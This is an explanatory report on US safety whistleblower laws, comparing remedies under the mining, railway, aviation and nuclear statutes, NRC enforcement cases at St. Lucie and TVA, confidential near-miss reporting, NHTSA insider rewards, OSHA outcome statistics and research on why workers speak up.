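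Employers object that the threshold is far too low. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under the Mine Act* (2014), written for mine operators, calls it "effectively meaningless" and says that challenges rarely succeed. An operator that fired a miner for a dangerous mistake may have to let that miner back into the mine. If it chooses economic reinstatement instead, it pays the miner but gets no work in return. Fisher Phillips' *Mining MSHA* (2021) adds that the payments may continue even if the miner finds another job. Crowell & Moring also points out that a miner paid this way has little reason to hurry the case.

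An operator that wins generally cannot recover what it paid a miner to stay at home. *Hildreth v. Teck Alaska* was a limited exception. MSHA decided that there had been no retaliation but did not tell the company, which then overpaid the miner by almost $10,000. The judge held the miner liable for $4,739.97, to be deducted from any back pay he later won. If he lost, the judge would decide then whether he had to repay anything.

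Employers have won a more important limit in two appeals courts, which ruled that reinstatement ends when MSHA finds no violation. From 2006 the commission had kept reinstatement in force after MSHA rejected a complaint, as long as the miner pursued the case alone. The Sixth Circuit rejected that policy in the case of a roof bolter named Gray, which Justia's *N. Fork Coal Corp. v. Fed. Mine Safety & Health Review Comm'n* (2012) summarises. The Seventh Circuit (2012) soon ruled the same way in the case of a worker named Peter Dunne. The Sixth Circuit found the statute ambiguous and relied partly on 27 years of earlier practice, while the Seventh thought Congress had clearly tied reinstatement to the government's support.

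That limit answers much of the employers' objection. In the states those courts cover, a weak complaint should cost an operator at most a few months' wages if MSHA meets its deadline, and an operator that lets the miner work gets his labor in return. But if MSHA wrongly rejects a miner's case, he loses those wages just when he has to pay for his own lawyer.

MSHA has sought few of these orders across the whole industry. It made 39 requests for temporary reinstatement in fiscal year 2012, a record at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department's MSHA places increased emphasis on miner discrimination complaints*. The average had been seven a year before October 2009. In 2014 it made 45. These counts do not include operators that settled because they expected a request.

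### What the worker can win

Most of these laws aim to put the worker in the position they would have been in without the retaliation. The first remedy is reinstatement. The railway law specifies that workers return with the seniority they would have had, which matters because seniority often decides who gets the better shifts on the railways. Back pay covers lost wages, and the railway, trucking and mining laws mention interest on it.

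Compensatory damages cover other harm, such as medical bills or emotional distress, and none of the statutes in the table caps them. The railway law's $250,000 limit applies only to punitive damages, which punish an employer for especially bad conduct, so Fresquez could win a judgment of more than $1.7 million against BNSF.

The Labor Department cannot award punitive damages to aviation or nuclear workers. But if a nuclear employer disobeys the department's order, a court that enforces it can add exemplary (punitive) damages. Section 11(c) gives workers the weakest procedure, yet it allows punitive damages without a stated cap. Workers can get them only if the Secretary of Labor decides to sue.

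An employer that loses an AIR21 case also has to pay the worker's reasonable legal costs, including lawyers and expert witnesses, if the worker asks. Without this rule, many workers could not find a lawyer, because the fees in a long case can exceed the lost wages. The rule is deliberately one-sided, so an employer that wins can recover at most $1,000 in legal fees, and only if the complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

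To compare the remedies, suppose a railway worker, an airline worker and a miner each earn $80,000 a year. Their employers fire them for reporting safety hazards, and each worker wins after 18 months. The railway and airline workers are out of work throughout because OSHA does not issue a preliminary order in their cases. The miner returns after two months under a temporary order and works until the case ends. Each worker also proves $20,000 in medical bills and distress, and none has other earnings.

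| | Railway worker | Airline worker | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages during the case | None | None | $106,667 for 16 months of work |
| Back pay | $120,000 | $120,000 | $13,333 for the first two months |
| Medical bills and distress | $20,000 | $20,000 | Uncertain, as the statute does not mention them |
| Punitive damages | Up to $250,000 | None | None named in the statute |
| Total before interest and legal fees | $140,000 to $390,000 | $140,000 | At least $120,000 |

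The miner's total is the lowest, but most of it is paid as a monthly wage while the case continues. If all three workers lost at the end of the 18 months, the miner would keep the $106,667 and the railway and airline workers would receive nothing. If instead MSHA rejected the complaint after three months and the miner worked in a state covered by the Sixth or Seventh Circuit, the miner would have received only one month's pay, or $6,667, under the temporary order.

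Other earnings normally reduce back pay. If the airline worker had immediately found another job at $60,000 a year, her lost wages would be $20,000 a year, or $30,000 in total. With no punitive damages available, her award would come to $50,000. An airline might consider that a small price to get rid of someone who keeps reporting defects.

### Arbitration clauses and waived rights

Many American employers require new staff to agree to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually private and without a jury, and the parties have very limited rights of appeal. A kick-out right is much less useful to someone who has signed such an agreement.

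The trucking law contains the same ban on waiving rights as the railway and transit laws, but none of the three mentions arbitration, and a ban on waivers may not be enough to prevent it. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration agreement even though the consumer law in that case prohibited waivers. Congress added an explicit ban on forced arbitration to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010 to protect securities whistleblowers. A court could reasonably infer that the transport laws, which lack that wording, do not ban it.

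This gap matters less in transport than elsewhere. The Federal Arbitration Act, which makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, exempts the employment contracts of railway workers and other transport workers. Some state laws also support arbitration, so exempt workers can still be required to arbitrate in some cases, but a train engineer or long-distance truck driver has a good chance of avoiding arbitration. An office worker at a railway or trucking company might not.

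The nuclear, aviation and mining laws and section 11(c) do not ban waivers or forced arbitration. This matters less for miners and workers who rely on section 11(c), because the government usually brings the case and a worker's contract with an employer does not bind the government. Aviation workers have no right to take an AIR21 retaliation claim to a trial court, even if they have not signed a waiver or arbitration agreement.

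Nuclear workers are the most exposed to forced arbitration. An engineer at a nuclear power station can take her complaint from the Labor Department to court after a year. But if her contract has an arbitration clause, her employer can ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator, and she is unlikely to qualify for the exemption for transport workers. She might do better to stay with the department, even though it is slow.

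## What can safety regulators do beyond the worker's own case?

A retaliation claim can win back a job or lost wages, but only after an employer has punished a worker, and only if that worker is willing to pursue the claim. It also doesn't directly address the hazard. Some agencies have tools that don't depend on the worker bringing a case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a company for retaliation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from aviation and railway workers, and the car-safety regulator can pay insiders for information about dangerous defects.

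### Punishing retaliation at nuclear plants

The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.7 prohibits nuclear licence holders, applicants and their contractors from discriminating against employees for protected activity. It bans much the same conduct as the nuclear whistleblower statute, but the regulator brings the case. Sanctions include fines and the denial, suspension or revocation of a licence (NRC 2007). The agency has its own criminal investigators and can bar individual managers from nuclear work. It cannot order back pay or reinstatement, so a worker who wants either must still file with the Labor Department.

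A case at the St. Lucie plant in Florida shows how this works when the evidence is good. In March 2017 a part-time employee of the contractor Framatome was supervising a refuelling team there and was due to do the same job next at the Turkey Point plant. On March 13 he filed a report in St. Lucie's internal system for recording problems, questioning a requirement that Framatome staff wear several dosimeters, which measure radiation dose. The next day a regional vice-president of Florida Power & Light, which ran both plants, emailed the text of the report to a Framatome vice-president and then phoned him about the worker's move to Turkey Point. The Framatome vice-president ordered the assignment cancelled that same day, and the worker found out on March 16.

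The companies argued that the NRC's only evidence was timing, that they had sound business reasons, and that the worker had suffered no real harm. The NRC answered each point in its letter, *St. Lucie Plant* (2019). Colleagues at both companies spoke very highly of the worker. The refuelling shutdown had been the plant's shortest in many years, and his part of it had caused only minimal delays. As a part-timer he was paid only when he worked, so losing an assignment meant losing pay. The Florida Power & Light vice-president's testimony also differed from other witnesses'. The vice-president later gave his employer a journal of the shutdown to support his account, and the company passed it to the NRC in December 2018. A month later the company told the NRC that it doubted the journal was authentic. The NRC concluded that the vice-president had deliberately supplied inaccurate information.

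In September 2019, two and a half years after the cancelled assignment, the NRC proposed a fine of $232,000. Florida Power & Light said it would not contest the fine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A worker is fired after raising a health and safety concern*. The NRC also barred the vice-president, who had by then left the company, from NRC-licensed work for five years (NRC, 2019). Framatome received a less severe notice of violation, according to the NRC's *2019 Non-Licensee Actions*. A fine of $232,000 is a minor expense for a large utility. The ban was probably the stronger deterrent, because it applied to the person who made the decision and no employer could bear it for him.

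### Chilled work environments

The NRC also tries to act before anyone loses a job. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expected licence holders to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The opposite is a chilled work environment, where several people or a whole group believe that management discourages them from raising safety concerns. This belief may come from one dismissal, a change of policy or a manager's temper, and it can keep people quiet even if the dismissal was fair.

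When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction, it usually sends a chilling effect letter, also called a chilled work environment letter. The letter describes the problem and asks for a plan to fix it. It carries no fine, and a policy statement is not legally binding. But the letter is public, and the NRC inspects the plant afterwards and can later turn the company's promises into a binding order.

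The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) went through most of this process at its Watts Bar plant. In 2009, after similar problems, the NRC ordered TVA to review any proposed dismissal or other serious action against a nuclear worker before taking it. The reviewers had to ask whether the action was lawful and whether other employees would see it as retaliation, even if it was legitimate.

In January 2016 someone complained to TVA's inspector general about the atmosphere in the Watts Bar operations department, and the inspector general told the NRC. The NRC (2016) announced a chilling effect letter that March. It had found that some operations employees may not have felt free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room may have put undue pressure on the licensed operators who run the reactors. TVA had 30 days to reply with a plan.

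TVA's attempts to investigate itself went badly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* quotes the inspector general's finding that TVA management had "inappropriately influenced" a supposedly independent inquiry. TVA's employee concerns office had told the investigators what they could put in their report and had written the executive summary for them.

An NRC inspection in late 2016 found that Watts Bar had not been following the 2009 order. From November 2014 to August 2016, the responsible vice-president had not completed the review form for multiple actions against employees and contractors. TVA asked for mediation. The NRC (2017) agreed to impose no fine in return for TVA accepting a long list of duties across its three nuclear plants.

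The NRC's order, *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017), requires a board headed by a vice-president or someone more senior to review every proposed suspension, dismissal for cause and compulsory layoff. Outside auditors had to check that process every quarter for a year and twice a year for two more. TVA also had to judge its nuclear vice-presidents and plant managers partly on how well they protected employees who raised concerns. No court could have granted anything like this to a single worker, and the measures also covered people who had never complained.

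### How the NRC's largest TVA case collapsed

In August 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a fine of $606,942 against TVA and a five-year ban for one of its former vice-presidents. The agency accused TVA of retaliating against two employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. By November 2021 it had withdrawn the accusation, the fine and the ban.

The dispute began in March 2018, when TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing complained that several colleagues were harassing and undermining her. A TVA lawyer investigated. TVA put one of the accused, an employee at the Sequoyah plant, on paid leave, and he resigned to take another job. The other accused employee, in the corporate licensing group, had repeatedly told the vice-president that the director used company procedures to punish people. TVA's lawyers called this a pattern of harassment and recommended dismissal.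 A review board then found that the employee's safety concerns had played no part in the proposed dismissal, and TVA fired the employee in January 2019.

NRC staff thought the investigation and the review board were "cover" for retaliation. A licensing board of the agency's own judges heard the vice-president's challenge and found no evidence for the staff's theory. The commissioners who head the NRC agreed with the board in January 2021, and the staff dropped the cases against both managers a week later.

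The fine against TVA itself was dropped next. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2021), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board held that 10 CFR 50.7 covers only retaliation that changes a worker's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". On that reading, the rule does not cover a manager's complaint, the investigation it sets off, or a period of paid leave. The board kept the charge over the firing because the disputed facts needed a hearing. Five days later the NRC withdrew that charge too, in its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021). Nobody has ruled on whether TVA fired the employee for raising concerns.

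The board's reading follows the rule's wording closely, but it allows an employer to frighten a department into silence by investigating anyone who complains, and to send that person home on full pay during the investigation.

The case also exposed a weakness in the 2017 order. The NRC had required review boards to catch retaliatory dismissals at TVA, but the board's approval became some of the best evidence for the defence. That may be appropriate if the reviewers examined the case carefully and were right. But when a company's senior staff rely on its lawyers' account of the facts, their review can also make a bad decision look careful. The outside audits that TVA had to commission are a better safeguard, provided the auditors check the facts themselves, not just the paperwork.

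### What workers tell the NRC

Anyone can report a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls it an allegation until someone has established whether it is true. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, slightly fewer than the 268 in 2023 but well above the totals for 2020 to 2022. Over five years, the agency substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear materials.

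Claims of retaliation succeed less often. They were the largest category at reactors in 2024, but only 41 percent included enough facts to suggest that retaliation might have happened. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had upheld none of that year's claims, though most of those that deserved an investigation were still open. Of the plausible claims it had closed, workers had withdrawn 83 percent after the agency offered them mediation or an investigation. The figures don't show why. Some workers may have settled privately or found another job, and some may have decided that an investigation wasn't worth the trouble because it couldn't get them their wages.

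The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* shows 23 new discrimination investigations in fiscal year 2025, up from 11 in 2021.

The NRC can also use allegations to spot problems at a particular plant. A rise may mean that more is going wrong, or that workers have stopped trusting their managers and are reporting to the NRC instead. The agency compares each site's reports from workers with the median, which was three per operating site in 2024, and looks more closely at the outliers. That year St. Lucie had 20, five times as many as in 2023. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers, because of how senior management had behaved. This was five years after the fine at the same plant. Follow-up inspections in 2025 found no new problems. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations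 by CY Received*, which counts allegations from all outside sources, shows the plant's total falling from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025.

The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, even to St. Lucie, but it has since sent one to the nuclear company Holtec (NRC, 2026). It is uncertain how much of this oversight will last. According to a letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the NRC is revising 47 regulations under an executive order, along with its oversight process for reactors. In the letter, the agency is asked whether it has considered the combined effect on safety.

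### Confidential reports in aviation

The NRC's system mostly handles reports about what someone else has done. But much of what a safety regulator needs to know concerns people's own mistakes, which they have good reason to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

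The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can use it.

A report arrives with the sender's name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back as proof of filing, and remove names and other identifying details from what they keep. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert the FAA or an airport to an urgent one, and it puts many of the reports in a public database.

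In return the FAA makes two promises. It will not use the reports as evidence in enforcement, and it will often waive the penalty if it learns of a violation some other way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on a Monday and air traffic control notices. The FAA can still record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the time when she learned of it.
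- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

The confidentiality has limits too. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it on with the reporter's name attached. The FAA's promise does not bind the pilot's employer, though many airlines run separate programmes with similar protections for staff.

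NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years has typically received around 100,000 a year. It says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The NRC, by comparison, receives a few hundred allegations a year. The gap suggests that people will report a great deal when reporting is easy and protects them from punishment, but it proves little about which workers are braver, because the industries are very different in size and the two systems collect different things. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file.

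### Close calls on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration started a similar system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), in 2007. NASA now also receives these reports and removes the names. The important difference is that a railway must first join by signing an agreement with its unions and the regulator. The agreement bars the railway and the regulator from punishing workers for events they report properly, but it generally doesn't cover deliberate violations or accidents. A team from the railway, the unions and the regulator then studies the anonymous reports and recommends changes.

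This protects workers from discipline by their employer, which the aviation system does not. It suits an industry where, as the BNSF cases showed, workers fear their managers at least as much as the government. A conductor who runs through a misaligned switch without derailing can explain that the signs are hard to see at night, and the railway can move them before a heavier train derails there.

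A 2012 evaluation for the Federal Railroad Administration found that one pilot site moved about 31 percent more railcars between incidents after joining the program. This is only one site, and its managers and unions had volunteered, so they may have been readier than most to improve.

The main weakness of C3RS has been low participation. Amtrak, commuter railways and some smaller freight lines joined, but for years the largest freight railways stayed out. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, those railways promised to take part, but then argued over the terms. They worried that a careless worker could repeatedly escape discipline by filing reports. Unions replied that workers would not report if they might still be punished. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern began a one-year trial for about 1,000 workers at three locations,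 and BNSF soon followed with about 650 dispatchers, in each case a small fraction of the workforce.

The railways' concern about repeat offenders is reasonable, and aviation's five-year condition already addresses it. A similar condition for railways could limit how often a worker avoids discipline while keeping the system open to reports of honest mistakes. But as long as joining is voluntary, a railway that punishes workers for reporting injuries can decline to join.

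### Paying insiders in the car industry

Near-miss systems work best when nobody is deliberately hiding anything. To address cases where a carmaker knows about a defect and delays a recall, Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015, which lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reward whistleblowers who are employees or contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers or dealerships. Their information must be original and concern a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to report that is likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. If it leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the agency may pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects.

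NHTSA's first whistleblower award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai for 26 years. In 2016 he brought the agency evidence that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were mishandling a fault that could make engines seize or catch fire. Hyundai fired him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties over late recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles and inaccurate reports to the agency. The penalties totaled $210 million, but only $81 million was cash due at once. The rest was spending on safety measures, or payments deferred provided the companies kept to the agreement. In November 2021 NHTSA gave Kim the maximum 30 percent of the cash, a little over $24 million.

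The agency paid him before it had written the programme's rules. Congress had wanted the rules by mid-2017, but NHTSA did not issue the final version until December 2024. For the more than seven years in between, anyone deciding whether to risk their career had to guess how the programme would treat them. The final rules explain how to submit information and give whistleblowers 90 days to claim an award after the agency announces a qualifying case.

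One argument for paying whistleblowers is fairness. People who expose their employers often lose their careers, and a retaliation award usually covers only the losses they can prove. A reward does not require proof of retaliation. It may also bring in evidence that a regulator would never find by itself. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds they studied in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap is large, although healthcare differs in other ways and it is easier to put a dollar value on fraud than on danger.

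The car law deals fairly well with the common objection that rewards tempt people to go straight to the regulator instead of telling the company. If the company has an internal channel that protects employees from retaliation, a whistleblower who doesn't use it can lose the award, unless they reasonably expected retaliation or the company already knew. This encourages internal reporting, whereas the Dodd-Frank rule under which Paul Somers lost his case encourages workers to go to the regulator.

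The harder objection is that this scheme's incentive is weakest when a warning would do the most good. An engineer who persuades a carmaker to fix a fault before anyone is hurt earns nothing, because there is no penalty to share, while an engineer whose company hides the fault for years may become rich. Few people are likely to delay reporting a lethal defect in the hope of a larger award, especially since someone else could report it first. Because of the $1 million threshold, information that leads to a $900,000 penalty also earns nothing, while information that leads to a $1.1 million penalty would earn between $110,000 and $330,000.

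Rewards also depend on a regulator willing and able to impose large penalties, and on the company having broken a rule. They fit a case like Hyundai's, where the law already required a recall and an insider had the documents. They offer little to a worker who suspects a danger that no rule covers, or who has only a near miss to report.

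## Do these laws work?

A whistleblower law can help workers who suffer retaliation, persuade more workers to speak up, and prevent accidents, but it may do one of these without the others. Figures on help for workers who suffer retaliation are plentiful but hard to interpret. The best evidence on accidents comes from laws other than the federal industry statutes.

### How often workers get relief

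OSHA's latest published outcomes for each statute cover fiscal year 2023. A merit finding means that OSHA sided with the worker. The last column of the table shows merit findings and settlements combined, as a share of all decisions.

| Law | New cases | Decisions | Merit findings | Settlements | Dismissals | Withdrawn or moved to court | Favourable to worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 2,309 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 | 26% |
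| Trucking | 361 | 333 | 0 | 83 | 212 | 38 | 25% |
| Railways | 134 | 177 | 1 | 31 | 110 | 35 | 18% |
| Food | 86 | 71 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 15 | 17% |
| Aviation | 64 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 | 17% |
| Public transit | 15 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 21% |
| Nuclear | 13 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 13% |
| Pipelines | 7 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 20% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 3,243 | 3,649 | 23 | 868 | 2,154 | 604 | 24% |

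OSHA made only 23 merit findings in 3,649 decisions, so nearly all the workers who got anything got it by settling. Overall, outcomes have changed little since fiscal year 2007, when OSHA's database showed an outcome favourable to the worker in 21 percent of cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lowered that figure to 19 percent in *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) after finding that some of the recorded settlements were really dismissals or withdrawals.

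A settlement may also be worth very little. GAO read 288 of the 2007 agreements and found that about 90 percent included a payment. The payments averaged $5,288 under section 11(c) and $6,617 under the trucking law, compared with $133,575 for people who reported securities fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Higher salaries in finance probably explain part of that gap. But OSHA's figures count a settlement as a success even if a truck driver lost a job and received only $6,617, perhaps two months' wages at the time.

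A higher percentage of favourable outcomes for workers doesn't mean a law is better. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, workers got a favourable outcome in 27 percent of decisions under section 11(c) but only 14 percent under the railway law, even though the railway law gives them a longer deadline, an easier burden of proof and the right to take their case to court. About 9 percent of the railway cases moved from OSHA to federal court. These probably included some of the strongest cases, and OSHA's figures don't show how they ended.

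OSHA also screens complaints before it opens a case. In 2007 its staff could, with the worker's agreement, screen out a section 11(c) complaint that was late, outside OSHA's jurisdiction or missing a basic element of a claim. The five regional offices that GAO visited screened out about 590 complaints and investigated 861. One office screened out 222 and investigated 163, while another screened out two and investigated 73. An office that screens out most weak complaints will report a higher success rate than one that investigates them all, even if both treat workers identically. In fiscal year 2025 OSHA still opened far fewer cases (3,352) than it received complaints (14,125), though many of the other complaints belonged with another agency.

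Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects securities whistleblowers, is a useful historical comparison because it uses the same burdens of proof as the aviation and railway laws. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the act's first three years and reported that workers won 3.6 percent of cases at OSHA and 6.5 percent on appeal within the department. He concluded that officials had read the act too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Formal wins were still rare from fiscal year 2018 to 2023, when OSHA made nine merit findings in its 803 securities decisions, although another 156 cases ended in settlement.

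### Slow and incomplete investigations

The statutes give OSHA between 30 and 90 days to investigate a complaint. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) covers a sample of complaints from October 2010 to September 2018 in the region that includes California. A former OSHA investigator had alleged that the regional office was failing the people who complained to it. The auditors found that 88 percent of the investigations overran the legal limit, by an average of 634 days, and that 96 percent lacked at least one essential element. They found no misconduct, and attributed the problems partly to caseloads about double the national average.

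Region IX was probably an extreme case, but the rest of the country was slow too. By 2020, investigations took an average of 279 days, 41 days longer than in 2015, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group that summarised another of the inspector general's audits.

OSHA has since become faster by at least one measure. In fiscal year 2025 it set up special teams for its oldest cases, and the average age of an open investigation fell from 187 days to 151, according to OSHA's budget request for 2027. That average is still well over the legal limits, even though it counts only the time so far on unfinished cases. It is unclear whether the investigations have become more thorough. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Audit and Other Reports*, a list that runs to September 2026, contains no audit of the whistleblower programme after the one on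 Region IX.

OSHA has made these gains while its full-time posts for whistleblower work fell from 145 in fiscal year 2023 to 114 in 2026. The budget request gives both 141 and 114 for 2025, so it is unclear when most of the drop happened.

The same request also proposes leaving OSHA with only section 11(c) and 76 posts, and moving the other 24 laws and 38 posts to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The new office would handle every railway, aviation, trucking and nuclear complaint. OSHA argues that these cases have slowed its work on section 11(c). The employers' law firm Conn Maciel Carey points out in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that the proposed split roughly matches the caseload.

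The new office may lack expertise. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered GAO's 2009 survey had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or the aviation law, which OSHA considered two of its most complex statutes. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2010) found that OSHA had created two training courses but had not ensured that investigators attended. OSHA later put all its investigators through the training and gave the programme its own budget line. A new office would have to repeat some of this work.

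### Why a low success rate proves so little

Employers can argue that most workers lose because most complaints are weak. Filing is free, people often cannot tell why they were fired, and someone about to lose a job for good reasons may hope that alleging retaliation will help. Workers' advocates can answer that an agency that conducts incomplete investigations will miss good claims. Both are probably partly right, and the success rate cannot show whether weak complaints or incomplete investigations matter more.

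The success rate of complaints can fall because a law is working. Suppose that employers in one industry fire 100 workers a year for reporting hazards, and that another 100 workers wrongly believe they were fired for that reason. All 200 complain, and the agency judges every case correctly, so 50 percent of them win. Congress then raises the penalties, and employers fire only 10 workers a year for reporting hazards. The 100 mistaken complaints continue, so 10 workers in 110 win, or 9 percent, although the law has prevented 90 firings. Now suppose instead that Congress does nothing and employers still fire 100 workers for their reports, but 90 of those workers are too frightened or discouraged to complain. With the same 100 mistaken complaints, the success rate is again 9 percent.

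Appeals provide a rough check on whether OSHA dismisses good claims. The Labor Department's administrative law judges disposed of 207 appeals in fiscal year 2007, and 71 of them ended in a settlement or a decision for the worker. Employers can appeal too, so OSHA had not got all of these cases wrong. But OSHA issued only seven orders against employers that year, which suggests that most appeals came from workers it had turned down, many of whom evidently had claims worth something.

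Workers under section 11(c) could appeal only to a committee inside OSHA. The committee reviewed 69 cases in the same year and upheld OSHA in 68, and the worker in the other case withdrew. These claims were probably not all so much weaker than the ones the judges saw. An independent hearing gives the worker a new review of the evidence and gives the employer a reason to settle beforehand.

### John Barnett's seven years

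These percentages don't measure how a long wait affects the person who filed the complaint. John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in North Charleston, South Carolina. He told managers and the FAA about loose metal shavings, failing oxygen masks and undocumented defects, according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. In January 2017 he filed a retaliation complaint under AIR21, almost four years before Congress explicitly extended that law to aircraft manufacturers. He left Boeing the same year, in what Whistleblower Network News describes as a forced early retirement.

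OSHA dismissed the complaint in 2020, according to WeMoral, or in 2017, according to a news report reposted on the forum SkyGoFly. The case number on Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* to the department's judges, 2021-AIR-00007, fits 2020 better. If 2020 is right, OSHA spent about three years on an investigation for which the statute allows 60 days.

The reposted report quotes a March 2024 email from OSHA's chief of staff, Emily Hargrove, who had heard that the complaint was dismissed for lack of evidence that Boeing had violated the underlying laws. AIR21 requires only that a worker reasonably believed there was a violation, so if the email describes the decision accurately, OSHA may have applied the wrong test. Hargrove also asked, seven years after Barnett complained, whether anyone had passed his safety concerns to the FAA.

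Barnett took his case to an administrative law judge. He could not move it to federal court because AIR21 has no kick-out right. He was still giving a deposition, the sworn questioning before a hearing, when he died on March 9, 2024, apparently by suicide, and no judge had yet heard his case. His family sued Boeing for wrongful death and settled in 2025. WeMoral reports a figure of $50,000 from court papers.

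Nobody can say how much the delay contributed to Barnett's death. The whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, in *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024), said that slow Labor Department cases can add to the hardship whistleblowers face. Whistleblower Network News reports that advocates blamed understaffing and the gap in the law that lets employers ignore preliminary reinstatement orders. That gap cannot have affected Barnett, because OSHA dismissed his complaint and so never ordered Boeing to reinstate him. A kick-out right would have helped him more.

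His wait was long, but other workers have also had long waits. Among the aviation cases with known dates that the department's Administrative Review Board closed in fiscal year 2007, the time spent before the board ranged from 469 to 2,015 days. That doesn't include the time those workers had already waited for OSHA and then for a judge.

Delay can also affect people who never file. The report on SkyGoFly counts 32 whistleblower complaints against Boeing in three years. Other employees considering a complaint could see what had happened to Barnett. OSHA warns in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards.

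### Do more workers speak up?

Complaint statistics don't include people who stay silent, so researchers have to find them indirectly. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know about whistleblower programmes, doubt that regulators will investigate, and fear retaliation. A retaliation law directly addresses only the last of these.

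The best evidence that fear keeps workers quiet comes from unemployment insurance. When a state substantially raises its benefits, losing a job costs a worker less, while workplace hazards and the law on retaliation stay the same. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator about individual facilities after such increases. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly spurious.

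Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also found that the effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This supports their explanation, because a general change in the economy might have increased complaints everywhere, but it is harder to see why it would have increased them mainly in those firms.

The study did not test a whistleblower law, so it cannot show that AIR21 or the railway law has made anyone speak up. It does suggest that such a law needs to get money to workers quickly, as unemployment benefits do, because a worker deciding whether to report a hazard cares about paying next month's rent. The mining law's temporary reinstatement works in a similar way, but back pay awarded years later does not.

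Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked instead at people who did speak up. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and included Barnett's. For each case, they recorded 58 pieces of information from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave many results as ranges because the public record left some answers unclear.

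Between 57 and 67 percent of these 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their careers. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. At least 87 percent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, though at least a third also had a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. At least 43 percent reported despite fearing retaliation, and at least 40 percent did so despite doubting that anyone would act.

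Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out. They have no comparison group of people who kept quiet, so the study cannot show why some people speak up and others don't. They also think the 13 percent figure is too low for whistleblowers in general, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

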